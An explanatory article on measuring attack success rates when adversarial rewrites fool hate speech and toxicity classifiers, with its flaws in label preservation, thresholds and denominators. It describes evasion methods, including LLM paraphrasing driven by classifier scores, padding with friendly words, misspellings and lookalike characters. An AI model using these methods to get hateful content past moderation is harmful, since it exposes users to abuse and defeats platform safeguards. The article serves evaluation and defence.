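# Attack success rate for adversarial text against content classifiers, and its limits

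## Hate speech classifiers, rewritten text and the success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which rewriting a text changes an automatic classifier's verdict. A tester rewrites a set of texts or has a language model do it, submits the rewrites to the classifier and counts how many verdicts change. Researchers compute the ASR for many sorts of text classifier, including ones that sort film reviews and ones that look for machine-written prose. A hate speech classifier labels a post hateful or not hateful, and the attacker wants it to label a hateful post not hateful.

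*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a test of eight hate speech classifiers, follows the United Nations in defining hate speech as communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. The definitions in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also depend on the target, so hateful content about chess players, who are not a protected group, counts as harassment rather than hate.

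Large sites receive more posts than moderators can read, so a classifier sorts them first. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Perspective API, a free classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw is closing it, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. OpenAI's moderation model is also free. Companies that build language models use the same classifiers to clean training data and to check what a new model writes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 before its launch.

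### From score to verdict

A hate speech classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score indicates greater confidence that the text is hateful. To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to set a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it is classified as hateful.

Suppose a site sets its threshold at 0.5 and a user posts "People from [group] are selfish", naming a real ethnic or religious group. The target classifier, meaning the system under test, returns 0.72, so the verdict is "hateful" and the site hides the post. The user tries again with "People from [group] always put themselves first", which scores 0.41, and the verdict changes to "not hateful". This change of verdict between an original and its rewrite is a flip. The scores are made up, but they show that a flip depends on the site's threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the site would have hidden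 the rewrite too, and there would have been no flip.

The thresholds used in practice vary considerably. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the HateBench attacks with the original code's thresholds of 0.356 for Perspective, 0.5 for TweetHate (an open classifier trained on tweets) and 0.37 for OpenAI's current moderation model. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for a comment platform, defaults to 0.8 on Perspective's toxicity scale. OpenAI also supplies a true-or-false flag for each category of harm, so developers don't have to choose a threshold themselves.

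Hartmann and colleagues explain why a Perspective score of 0.72 doesn't mean that 72 out of 100 posts like this are hateful. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, and the scores track neither the severity of a comment nor the share of annotators who would object to it. Perspective's main score also measures toxicity, which covers rudeness of every kind, so a researcher who uses it for hate speech is measuring something related but different. Scores can also change over time. OpenAI's *Moderation*, its guide for developers, warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Whether a rewritten post counts as a flip therefore depends on the threshold and the version of the classifier.

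### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it as before. The concept comes from computer vision, as *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) recounts. In a photograph, the alteration can be a shift in pixel values too small for anyone to see. The original and altered pictures then look identical, so the same answer is correct for both and nobody has to check.

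In text, a reader can see even the smallest edit, such as a swapped or missing character; in the words of *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), "all changes are perceptible". Lookalike letters and characters that take up no width on the screen come close to being exceptions. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) lists a 2024 attack of this type that cut one hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. But when a language model rewords a sentence, anyone can read the changes, and a very small one can reverse the meaning, as when adding "not" before "selfish" removes the insult.

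Researchers who brought the idea over to text had to put something in the place of invisibility. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced a widely used attack called TextFooler, require two things of an adversarial example X′ made from an original X:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the classifier's verdict, Sim is an automatic measure of how similar the two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the tester will accept. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives a broader list of possible conditions: the rewrite may have to keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original, and give a human reader no reason to suspect tampering. In the paper's surveys, people often found that rewrites from two leading attacks had lost the meaning or looked suspicious, which suggests that passing an automatic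 similarity check is much easier than satisfying a reader.

Attacks differ in how much of the text they change. A character-level attack misspells words or replaces letters with similar-looking symbols. A word-level attack replaces single words, mostly with synonyms. A sentence-level attack rephrases the whole text. Language models are well suited to sentence-level attacks, but they can make the smaller changes too.

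Attacks also differ in what the attacker can find out about the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's internals, including the gradients, which show which way each part of the input pushes the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the results, typically a verdict and a score. Commercial classifiers allow black-box access at most, but the attacker can still use the score to check whether the last edit helped, even when the verdict has not changed. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) based their attack on this feedback in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They gave a language model its earlier rewrites with their scores, asked for another, and repeated the step until the score fell below 0.5 or the model had made 50 updates.

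### Computing the rate

In its simplest form the measure is one division:

ASR = number of flips ÷ number of attempts

An attempt usually means one original text, however many rewrites the attacker tries on it. Shen and colleagues started from 120 texts that language models had written and that all three of their target classifiers had judged hateful. In one of their attacks a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, paraphrased each text. Against TweetHate they report an ASR of 0.833, which corresponds to 100 flips:

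100 ÷ 120 = 0.833, or 83.3%

Papers differ over which texts to count in the denominator, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated. However, when Becker and colleagues reran the HateBench attacks on the same 120 texts, most of their rates were within one percentage point of the originals.

### Why the measure took hold, and who uses it

A computer can do all of this unattended. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the procedure as a short program. The program takes a text and its existing label from a dataset and runs the classifier on the text. If the classifier is already wrong, the program skips the text. Otherwise it runs the attack and records a success or a failure. At the end it divides the number of successes by the number of texts attacked. Nobody reads the rewritten texts, although human annotators may have labelled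 the originals years earlier.

Automatic evaluation saves a lot of time and money. In HateBench, the paraphrase attack took an average of 0.14 seconds per text against TweetHate and 2.2 seconds against Perspective, so a run over 120 texts takes about 17 seconds for TweetHate and a little over four minutes for Perspective. The commercial classifiers cost nothing to query, and Becker and colleagues replicated the attacks at no extra expense. Human evaluation is harder to do at this scale. Jin and colleagues ran their automatic evaluation on 1,000 texts from each dataset but showed human judges adversarial versions of only 100 sentences per task. Becker and colleagues generated 16,524 texts for another part of their study and could not label them all by hand, so they used a language model for most of the labeling.

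Habit probably also helped the attack success rate (ASR) spread. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the use of Perspective in 241 research papers partly to its price and convenience, and partly to later researchers wanting results they could compare with earlier ones. The ASR has the same attractions, since it is a single percentage that other papers already report.

Platforms can use the attack success rate to test their filters. Publishers rely on classifier scores to warn commenters, help moderators review comments and let readers hide abuse, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. A filter that catches plain insults may still miss reworded ones. Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms consider attacking their own classifiers in internal exercises or outside competitions. They also sent their results to OpenAI and Jigsaw, which acknowledged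 them. Platforms can also use the rate to compare versions of a classifier. Becker and colleagues found OpenAI's newer moderation model slightly more robust than the one it replaced.

Researchers who design attacks use the ASR to rank their methods, with higher rates being better. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports a success rate of 51.5% for its method on a set of film reviews, against 48.8% and 48.6% for two rivals. Differences of about three points are enough to support a claim of progress, so it matters a lot whether each flip counted as a success really is one.

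Developers want the ASR to fall. One standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds successful rewrites to the training data so that the classifier learns to catch them. Developers use flips to identify which rewrites to add, then use the ASR to measure whether the training worked. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), on classifiers that detect machine-generated text, uses the ASR to measure the effect of training and treats a lower rate as stronger robustness.

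### The missing truth

All of these uses treat a flip as a mistake by the classifier, but the success count doesn't show whether it was one. If the attacker model, the language model that does the rewriting, changes the earlier post to "People from [group] are not selfish", the score falls to 0.2 and the verdict flips. The program counts this as a success, just as it did the rewrite that kept the insult, but this time the classifier is right because the insult is gone. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* already noted in 2019 that if the correct answer changes along with the classifier's answer, the example has defeated its own purpose.

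Shen and colleagues had three annotators read a sample of the rewrites and decide whether each was still hateful and still aimed at the same group. Only 39.1% of the paraphrases against TweetHate, the attack with the 83.3% success rate, met both conditions. Rewrites from the character- and word-level attacks met them much more often, at 71.4% to 100% depending on the attack and the classifier. Some of the paraphrases that failed may still have been real misses by TweetHate, because a paraphrase could stay hateful but target a different group. If a paraphrase was no longer hateful, TweetHate was right to label it "not hateful".

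Struppek and colleagues met the same difficulty with the small open models of 2024. Their most successful attacker, OpenChat 3.5, flipped the classification of 96.73% of 643 hateful posts. It also changed the posts more than any other model in the study, sometimes rewriting whole sentences, and some of those rewrites reversed the original meaning and removed the offence. When the researchers discarded any rewrite with more than ten changes per step, its success rate dropped to 45.41%. Part of that drop must come from the harder task, but we can't tell from the success rate how much comes from excluding posts that were no longer hateful.

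The error can also enter training data. A developer who collects rewrites that flipped the classifier's decision, for use in adversarial training, will normally give each one the label of its original. If the attacker model has removed the hate, the classifier then learns from a harmless sentence marked "hateful". An ASR of 83.3% could mean either that the filter misses most reworded hate speech or that it correctly lets through text from which a paraphraser has removed the hate.

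## Deciding what counts as a success

An 83.3% success rate allows both readings because it records only the flip. A tester who wants to tell them apart has to state, before running the attack, what a rewrite must do to count as a success. Call the original text x and the rewrite x′. F is the classifier's verdict, as before, and G is the gold label, meaning the label taken as true for a text, usually because human annotators chose it. A success then has to meet three basic conditions:

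- F(x) = G(x). The classifier was right about the original, which makes x an eligible text.
- F(x′) ≠ F(x). The verdict on the rewrite is different, so there is a flip.
- G(x′) = G(x). The rewrite deserves the same label as the original. This is label preservation.

If there are only two labels, a rewrite has fooled the classifier when the original text received its correct (gold) label, the rewrite received the other label, and the gold label stayed the same. The valid success rate is the share of eligible texts whose verdict flips while their gold label stays the same.

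With three labels, such as hateful, offensive and neither, a classifier can still be wrong about a rewrite that has lost its original label. For example, a rewrite may tone a hateful tweet down to an offensive one, and the classifier may call it "neither". Anyone testing such a classifier should also compare its verdict on the rewrite with the rewrite's correct label.

Depending on their purpose, testers can also require that x′ mean the same thing as x (meaning preservation) and read naturally enough that nobody suspects tampering.

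### What the plain rate tests

Plain ASR checks only whether the rewrite changes the classifier's label, sometimes with an automatic limit on how far the rewrite may stray from the original, as in the definition in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Unless the program skips texts that the classifier originally got wrong, it counts a correction as a successful attack, such as when the classifier misses a hateful post but catches the rewrite.

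The gold label of the rewrite plays no part in the calculation. For an eligible text and two possible labels, there are four outcomes:

| Verdict | Correct label | Classifier's verdict on the rewrite | Counted in the ASR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays | Wrong | Yes |
| Changes | Changes | Right | Yes |
| Stays | Stays | Right | No |
| Stays | Changes | Wrong | No |

The attack success rate (ASR) counts some correct verdicts as successful attacks, and it also misses some errors. If someone deletes "not" from "People from [group] are not selfish" and the classifier still answers "not hateful", it has missed an insult, but the ASR doesn't count this error because the answer didn't change. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) deals with attacks of this kind, which reverse a text's meaning while keeping most of its content and leaving the model's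 answer unchanged.

The need to preserve the label also makes an attack difficult. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that without this requirement, an attacker could flip a review classifier's output by replacing "amazing" with "awful". They list four criteria for a good adversarial text: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads fluently and keeps the original's label. They offer automatic scores for the first three and argue that only people can judge the last. Few of the attacks reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) took the correct answer into account.

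For attacks that make larger changes to images, *SCOOTER* (2025) explicitly requires that the label people would most probably give be the same for the original and altered pictures. Its definition also requires that a person who sees only the altered picture doesn't notice the alteration.

Some recent work on text reports the ASR separately from text quality, which Becker and colleagues score by similarity and fluency. In one of their runs, TextFooler reached an ASR of 0.917 against Perspective, with a similarity score of 0.878. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks classifiers for toxicity, spam and other unwanted content, also reports the two separately and averages its quality scores over the successful attacks. Such averages can't identify the invalid flips. Average similarity could be high whether every rewrite drifted a little or most barely changed and a few reversed their meaning.

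*destroR* (2025), a study of classifiers for Bangla text, requires a minimum similarity score and lists the lack of a human check on meaning and labels among its limitations. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) included such a check. Annotators labelled 690 claims rewritten with 23 techniques, and the researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the correct label in more than 80% of cases. Together, those fifteen preserved it in 90.22% of cases. Most of the failures were claims that had become too vague to verify, and very few had switched between true and false. About one rewrite in ten still failed the label condition because the researchers had excluded techniques rather than individual texts.

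### The two directions of a flip

An attack can make a classifier pass a hateful text as harmless, so the site leaves abuse online, or flag a harmless text as hateful, so the site may hide an innocent person's post. The first kind of attack is tested on hateful texts that the classifier originally caught, and the second on harmless texts that it originally let through. If a success rate pools the two, a platform can't use it to tell which problem it has.

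Most attacks go from hateful to harmless, but the label condition matters just as much in the other direction. Suppose an attacker model rewrites 100 harmless sentences, all of which the classifier had passed, and the classifier flags 40 of the rewrites. The ASR is 40%. Reviewers then read the 40 and find that 25 have become hateful. The classifier was right to flag those, so it made only 15 errors:

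valid success rate = (40 − 25) ÷ 100 = 15%

The classifier may also be wrong about some of the 60 rewrites it did not flag. If the reviewers read those and found that 10 had become hateful, the classifier would have made 25 errors on the 100 rewrites. Fifteen would be false alarms, and 10 would be misses that neither rate includes.

Reviewers can't do this sorting until they know which label they are checking. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, added a common curse word to friendly sentences and sent them to Perspective. The score for "I love you" rose from 0.02 to 0.77, and for "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82. None of the sentences was hateful, so in a test of hate speech detection these are false alarms. But Perspective scores toxicity, and someone might reasonably call a sentence with a curse word toxic. Gröndahl and colleagues concede that the line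 between true and false positives is unclear, but suggest treating a flag as a false positive at least when its only cause is a curse word that isn't aimed at any person or group.

In the same study, before any tweets were altered, four of five classifiers labelled only 23% to 40% of the offensive but non-hateful ones as non-hateful. If a tester started from tweets like these, most would be ineligible because the classifier had already mislabelled them as hateful. The rest would be the ones easiest for it to classify correctly, so a low attack success rate on them would be weak evidence of how it treats offensive but non-hateful posts in general.

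*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for hateful and harmless posts when language models act as moderators. The attack did not alter the posts being judged, so their gold labels stayed the same. Provided those labels were right, every correct verdict that the attack reversed became an error. The table gives accuracy on one of the paper's two datasets, social media posts about stereotypes, before the attack and under whichever version of the attack lowered each model's overall accuracy most.

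| Model | Hateful posts: before → after | Harmless posts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.3% → 53.8% | 80.2% → 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an attack made a model misjudge harmless posts or hateful ones. Gemma's overall accuracy fell from 78% to 45%, and nearly all of that loss came from harmless posts. GPT-5.1 lost about 20 points on harmless posts and about 20 on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Gemma, was easier to push towards passing hateful posts than towards flagging harmless ones.

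### Three meanings of "benign"

Papers on adversarial text often use the word "benign", which can mean at least three things. A text may be benign according to the classifier, because its score is below the threshold. It may be benign in fact, because its gold label is "not hateful". Or it may look benign, meaning that a reader wouldn't suspect tampering.

A text can be judged not hateful by the classifier, be harmless in fact, or look inconspicuous to a reader, and it can easily have one of these properties without the others. A hateful post full of odd misspellings may get past the classifier even though any reader can see both the hate and the tampering. A polite, fluent rewrite may have nothing hateful left in it, in which case the classifier is right to let it through. "The attacker made the text benign" could mean that the attack succeeded because the classifier passed the text, or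 that it failed because the text is no longer hateful, so it is safer to write "judged not hateful", "harmless" or "inconspicuous".

In security writing, "benign" can also mean "not yet altered". TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introduction to an open-source library of attacks, uses the word this way when it describes changes to "benign inputs". In a test of hate speech detection, a benign input in this sense may well be a hateful post.

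### Why the directions are not symmetrical

Adding hateful material to an ordinary text makes it hateful, but adding harmless material to a hateful text may leave it as hateful as before. A post with one hateful sentence and nine friendly ones is still hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues base their criticism of hate speech classifiers on this asymmetry. In their terms, hatefulness depends on the presence of hateful material, whereas a classifier decides by prevalence, or which kind of material dominates the text.

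A toy classifier makes the difference clear. Suppose it scores each sentence separately and takes the average. The hateful sentence scores 0.9 and each of the nine friendly ones scores 0.1:

(0.9 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.18

With a threshold of 0.5, the post passes easily. If the classifier used the highest sentence score instead, the post would score 0.9 no matter how many friendly sentences surrounded the hateful one.

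The classifiers in the 2018 study behaved somewhat as if they averaged sentences, though real classifiers don't literally do this. The researchers appended between 10 and 50 common words to hateful posts and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flags that are correct. It fell from 0.70 to 0.27 for one classifier and from 0.75 to 0.48 for another. Adversarial training raised both to 0.68. Newer classifiers have weaknesses too. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report that adversarial changes can reduce state-of-the-art toxicity classifiers to near-zero accuracy. For one classifier, switching off a single internal component recovered up to 70.4 percentage points.

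How much checking a flip needs depends on the original post and on whether the attacker adds or deletes text. If an attacker only adds harmless words to a hateful post, the post usually stays hateful, so a flip is probably a real error. If an attacker adds words to a harmless post until the classifier flags it, any of those additions may have made the post hateful. An attacker model that rewrites whole sentences can also delete text, which reverses the risk. A hateful post can lose the words that made it hateful, while a harmless post stays harmless unless the deleted text was what made the rest acceptable.

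Even an attacker who only adds words can change the meaning of a text. "It is a lie that people from [group] are selfish" contains the original insult word for word but denies it. This counts against one remedy that Gröndahl and colleagues suggest, a return to methods that look for hateful keywords and ignore everything else. Such a method would resist padding, but it could flag people who quote an insult to condemn it. It might also flag friendly sentences containing a curse word, unless its word list was limited to terms that are hateful in themselves.

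### How much of the original must survive

Researchers who require more than a change in the classifier's decision disagree about how much of the original text a rewrite must keep. Some require the full meaning, others only the harmful message, and one group requires the rewrite to keep the original's label but contain a new type of harm.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* sets a strict standard. A rewrite must preserve the original's full meaning, because the correct answer will then normally stay the same. This is practical, since the rewrite can keep the original's gold label. But the paper notes that if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label. Hate speech detection has a similar problem, because replacing a group's ordinary name with a slur can make a harmless sentence hateful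 without changing its factual claim. So a check on meaning can't entirely replace a check on the label.

The strict rule also rejects some real failures. If a rewrite adds a complaint about the weather, or drops half of the original but keeps the insult, its meaning has changed, but it is still hateful, and a classifier that passes it has missed hate speech. When the researchers tightened one attack's requirements for meaning and grammar, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. That is a good reason to doubt the higher figure, but it doesn't mean the classifier was right in every case the tighter requirements excluded. The paper also allows for different uses. For example, people who download an illegally shared document may know that someone has altered it and not care, as long as the content is intact.

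In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reason that an abusive user wants to get an insult past the filter, so only the harmful message has to survive. They give top priority to fooling the detector, preserving that message and using few queries, and lower priority to small edits and fluent text. They accept that fluency matters more for spam and fake news, which work better when they look natural.

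Their experiments show that rewrites can fool a classifier but lose their harmful message. They attacked toxicity classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and had annotators score the rewrites on a scale where 2 meant that every sampled rewrite kept its harmful message. BERT-Attack, which replaces words, had an ASR of 56.8% on a set of tweets but scored only 0.35. On the same tweets, the stronger setting of a character-level attack called DeepWordBug had the highest ASR, 85.4%, and scored 1.03. The researchers' own method, ROCKET, came second at 72.4% and scored 1.98. Ranking by ASR alone would have put DeepWordBug first, although its rewrites were much less likely than ROCKET's to keep the harmful message. The comparison favours ROCKET, which the researchers designed around the goals they were measuring, but their warning that the success rates are overestimates once validity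 is considered applies to all the attacks.

Researchers also disagree about whether a rewrite should read naturally. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argued that misspelled and ungrammatical rewrites pose little threat to a real system, because grammar-checking software can catch them, and that they are acceptable only for making a classifier more robust. Chen and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that crude edits are what abusive users actually make and that small, careful ones matter more for training data. The 2018 results give each side some support. Typos cut one classifier's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.40, and a spell-checker restored it to 0.67. Another classifier's score fell from 0.69 to 0.23 and recovered only to 0.43. A tester can avoid much of this dispute by running the rewrites through everything the platform uses, including any spell-checker,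 because a clumsy rewrite that the platform's software repairs and then catches does not count as a flip.

If a rewrite has to keep only the harmful message, or only the label, then success depends more on how the dataset defines that label. The tweets in the BERT experiment came from a dataset with separate categories for hate speech, offensive language and neither. Chen and colleagues merged the first two into "hate", while one version that Gröndahl and colleagues used merged offensive tweets with ordinary ones. By Gröndahl and colleagues' count, the dataset had 1,430 hateful and 19,190 offensive tweets, so the original annotators had labeled only about 7% of the merged "hate" category as hate speech. If a rewrite tones a hateful tweet down to an offensive one and the classifier stops flagging it, the attack has succeeded under the first scheme because the tweet still counts as hate, but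 under the second scheme the classifier is correct.

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) also require novelty in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*. A rewrite must keep the label "toxic", fool Perspective and contain a type of harm that was missing from the original. The five types were identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit content. For each type, they took 25 comments that did not contain it, rewrote them with several methods, and measured how many rewrites fooled Perspective, how many contained the missing type, and how many did both.

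Few rewrites both fooled Perspective and contained the missing type. Polyjuice, a rewriting tool based on GPT-2, fooled Perspective with 35.1% to 48.6% of its rewrites, depending on the missing type, but at most 5.4% met both conditions. The researchers' own method, which used Google's PaLM 2, fooled Perspective with 21.6% to 32.4% of its rewrites, and 1.2% to 5.0% met both conditions. Another way of prompting PaLM 2 fooled Perspective with 57.2% of its rewrites when identity attacks were the missing type, but none met both conditions.

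These small percentages are rough because the researchers calculated them from samples of 50 texts, so 5% is two or three texts. PaLM 2 also classified the type of harm in each rewrite, and its accuracy ranged from 76% for insults to 86% for sexually explicit content, so its mistakes could account for much of a 5% rate. The main text reports no human check that the rewrites were still toxic, although the definition requires it. In one of the paper's examples, a comment containing a swear word becomes "This is insane, lock up Maryland instead!" The researchers present this as a failure to add a new type of harm, but it is doubtful whether the rewritten comment is still toxic.

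The novelty rule is also incompatible with the strict one, because a rewrite that turns an insult into a threat no longer says the same thing. Lal and colleagues were looking for kinds of abuse that a classifier has not yet learned to catch. Finding them helps a developer decide what training data to collect, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects a reworded version of the same post.

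In a test of rewording, a successful rewrite must at least keep the original's true label, because otherwise the flip may not be an error. Testers can apply the stricter conditions to the same flips and report each count. Suppose 60 of 100 eligible hateful posts flip. Annotators find that 35 of the 60 rewrites are still hateful, that 28 of those 35 make the same attack on the same group, and that 12 of the 28 also keep the rest of the meaning. The ASR is 60% and the valid success rate is 35%. A platform that wants to know how often rewording gets hate speech past its filter needs the 35% figure, or the 28% figure if it cares whether the original attack is preserved. A researcher who claims that the classifier changes its verdict when only the wording changes can count only the 12%.

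## Choosing the texts, the threshold and the denominator

The 100 posts in the last example were all eligible. A real dataset of hateful posts will include some that the classifier misses before anyone rewrites them. The success rate depends on whether the tester counts those posts, which posts the tester picks, and where the threshold is set.

### Three rates from one attack

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 hateful texts. The target classifier catches 800 of them and misses 200. The attacker model rewrites the 800, and 600 verdicts flip, so the classifier now catches only 200 of the 1,000. A tester could summarise this in three ways:

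- fall in accuracy: 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points
- rate on eligible texts: 600 ÷ 800 = 75%
- share of all texts now passed as harmless: (200 + 600) ÷ 1,000 = 80%

In *TextDecepter*, an attack on classifiers that return a label but no score, Saxena (2020) defined the attack success rate as the fall in each classifier's accuracy on 1,000 texts after the attack. This figure can't exceed the classifier's original accuracy. On short film reviews, a perfect attack would have scored about 80% against a small neural network that was originally 79.9% accurate, and about 86% against BERT, which was originally 85.8% accurate.

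In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded, the measure that gives 75% in the example.

The 80% version can result from a loosely worded definition. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* divides the number of changed texts that the classifier gets wrong by the total number of changed texts. The study used 170 film reviews, drawn at random from a test set on which the classifier was 93.8% accurate. At that accuracy, the classifier would get about ten of the 170 wrong before any change, and under this definition each of them would count as a success unless someone removed it first. HateBench similarly defines its rate as the fraction of rewritten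 texts that the classifier labels non-hateful, and relies on the earlier selection of texts to exclude those the classifier already missed.

If a paper gives the accuracy before the attack (a) and after it (b), readers can convert one rate into another:

fall = a − b  
rate on eligible texts = (a − b) ÷ a  
share wrong after the attack = 1 − b

The conversion assumes that the attack leaves alone any text the classifier already got wrong.

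The rate on eligible texts is the best one to call the ASR because it measures only the attack's effect. The 80% figure includes 200 texts that would have got through anyway, and the 60-point figure depends on both the strength of the attack and the quality of the classifier. The eligible rate also has the same denominator as the valid success rate, so the difference between them is the share of eligible texts with an invalid flip.

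However, comparing classifiers by their eligible rates can be misleading. In the paper that introduced the *TextAttack* software library, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to classify film reviews, then retrained it on rewrites from different attacks. The table shows three versions of the network under DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The last three columns are calculated from the two accuracies.

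| Version of the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall (points) | Rate on eligible texts | Share wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.30% | 23.46% | 53.8 | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Trained against DeepWordBug (75 rounds) | 73.16% | 44.74% | 28.4 | 38.8% | 55.3% |
| Trained against TextFooler (20 rounds) | 61.85% | 40.09% | 21.8 | 35.2% | 59.9% |

Under attack, the version trained against TextFooler gets fewer reviews right than the version trained against DeepWordBug. It still looks the most robust on two measures, because it has the lowest attack success rate on eligible texts and the smallest fall in accuracy. It was already wrong about 38% of the reviews before the attack, so there were fewer correct classifications for the attack to change.

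A tester can avoid this by publishing the counts along with the rate, for example 1,000 texts, 800 caught and 600 flipped. A platform that wants to know how much hate speech could get past its filter would start from the 80% (the 200 texts missed originally plus the 600 flipped) and subtract any rewrites that are no longer hateful.

### The threshold

Moving the threshold changes which texts are eligible and how far the attacker has to lower each score. These effects can move the success rate in opposite directions. Suppose five hateful posts score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.40, and an attack lowers every score by 0.30.

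| Threshold | Eligible posts | Flips | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

At a threshold of 0.37, the two posts that flip are the borderline ones, which started only slightly above it. At 0.50, the classifier misses those two without any attack, so they are no longer eligible, and the ASR falls even though the filter has become more lenient. The three posts eligible at 0.50 are still eligible at 0.65, but their scores don't have to drop as much to fall below the threshold, so the ASR doubles.

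The threshold matters more for some classifiers than for others. Becker and colleagues calculated each classifier's F1 at many thresholds. TweetHate's F1 stayed nearly flat over a wide range, which suggests that it gives most texts either a high or a low score. F1 for Perspective and OpenAI's current moderation model had a clear peak and fell steeply on either side, which suggests that more of their scores lie in the middle. For these two, a small change in threshold could move many texts in or out of the eligible set. Two older classifiers, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, did well only within a narrow range of thresholds.

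A platform could reduce the ASR on hateful posts to zero by setting its threshold at zero, but it would then flag everything. Becker and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they chose the thresholds that gave the best overall F1 score. All but one of the classifiers wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including friendly ones. The problem disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the original HateBench results, so they attribute it to their thresholds. Studies that report the ASR on hateful posts should therefore also report the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags at the same threshold.

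### The choice of texts

A flip is meaningful only if the classifier was right at first, so the test has to exclude texts it misclassified. The remaining texts are the easier ones for that classifier, and the set will differ for another classifier. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest classifier was right 84.1% of the time and the weakest 69.6%. The researchers attacked 5,000 examples for the strongest and 4,024 for the weakest. Any difference between the two attack success rates could come partly from the difference in examples.

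Earlier studies usually sampled about 1,000 correctly classified texts, which Liu and colleagues warn may introduce selection bias. They report using all the correctly classified test texts instead, a total of 44,237 across fifteen pairings of a classifier with a dataset. This reduces random variation from sampling but does not change the effect of excluding misclassified texts.

Their other rules narrowed the population much further. They attacked only texts of 10 to 100 words, to keep running times down. BERT correctly classified 90.9% of the 25,000 test reviews in the IMDB film-review dataset, or roughly 22,700, but they attacked only 2,132. The average review in that dataset has 215 words, so the length limit probably explains most of the gap. Their method's 100% success rate against BERT on this dataset was therefore measured only on short reviews. They attacked exactly 5,000 texts in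 four of the fifteen pairings, which looks like a cap. They also counted any rewrite that changed more than 25% of the words as a failure, and some of the rates would presumably have been higher without that rule.

To compare several classifiers, a tester can attack only the hate speech that all of them caught, as Shen and colleagues did. Every classifier then faces the same texts, but the set excludes any post that even one of them missed, so the results may generalise poorly to subtler posts.

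The origin of the texts matters too. HateBench uses hate speech written by language models, and Becker and colleagues found that most classifiers did considerably better on it than on posts written by people. Perspective's F1 score was 0.933 on texts from GPT-3.5 and 0.484 on human-written posts, although its score on texts from some other models was not much higher than on the human-written posts. When the researchers generated a new dataset, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts. The hateful examples therefore came from models that still complied, and a quarter of these examples came from Mistral-Instruct, a small open model.

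They then attacked 120 texts from the new dataset. Some success rates rose and others fell, by an average of 4.7 points for Perspective and 3.8 for TweetHate. The largest change was for TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms. Its rate against TweetHate fell from 78.3% in the original study to 65.5% on the new texts.

The ranking of two attacks can change even between classifiers of the same type. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, the BAE attack beat the Genetic attack by 43.0% to 38.2% against one version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Against a separately trained version, Genetic led by 42.9% to 42.3%. Morris and colleagues say published attacks are hard to compare fairly because their data and target models differ.

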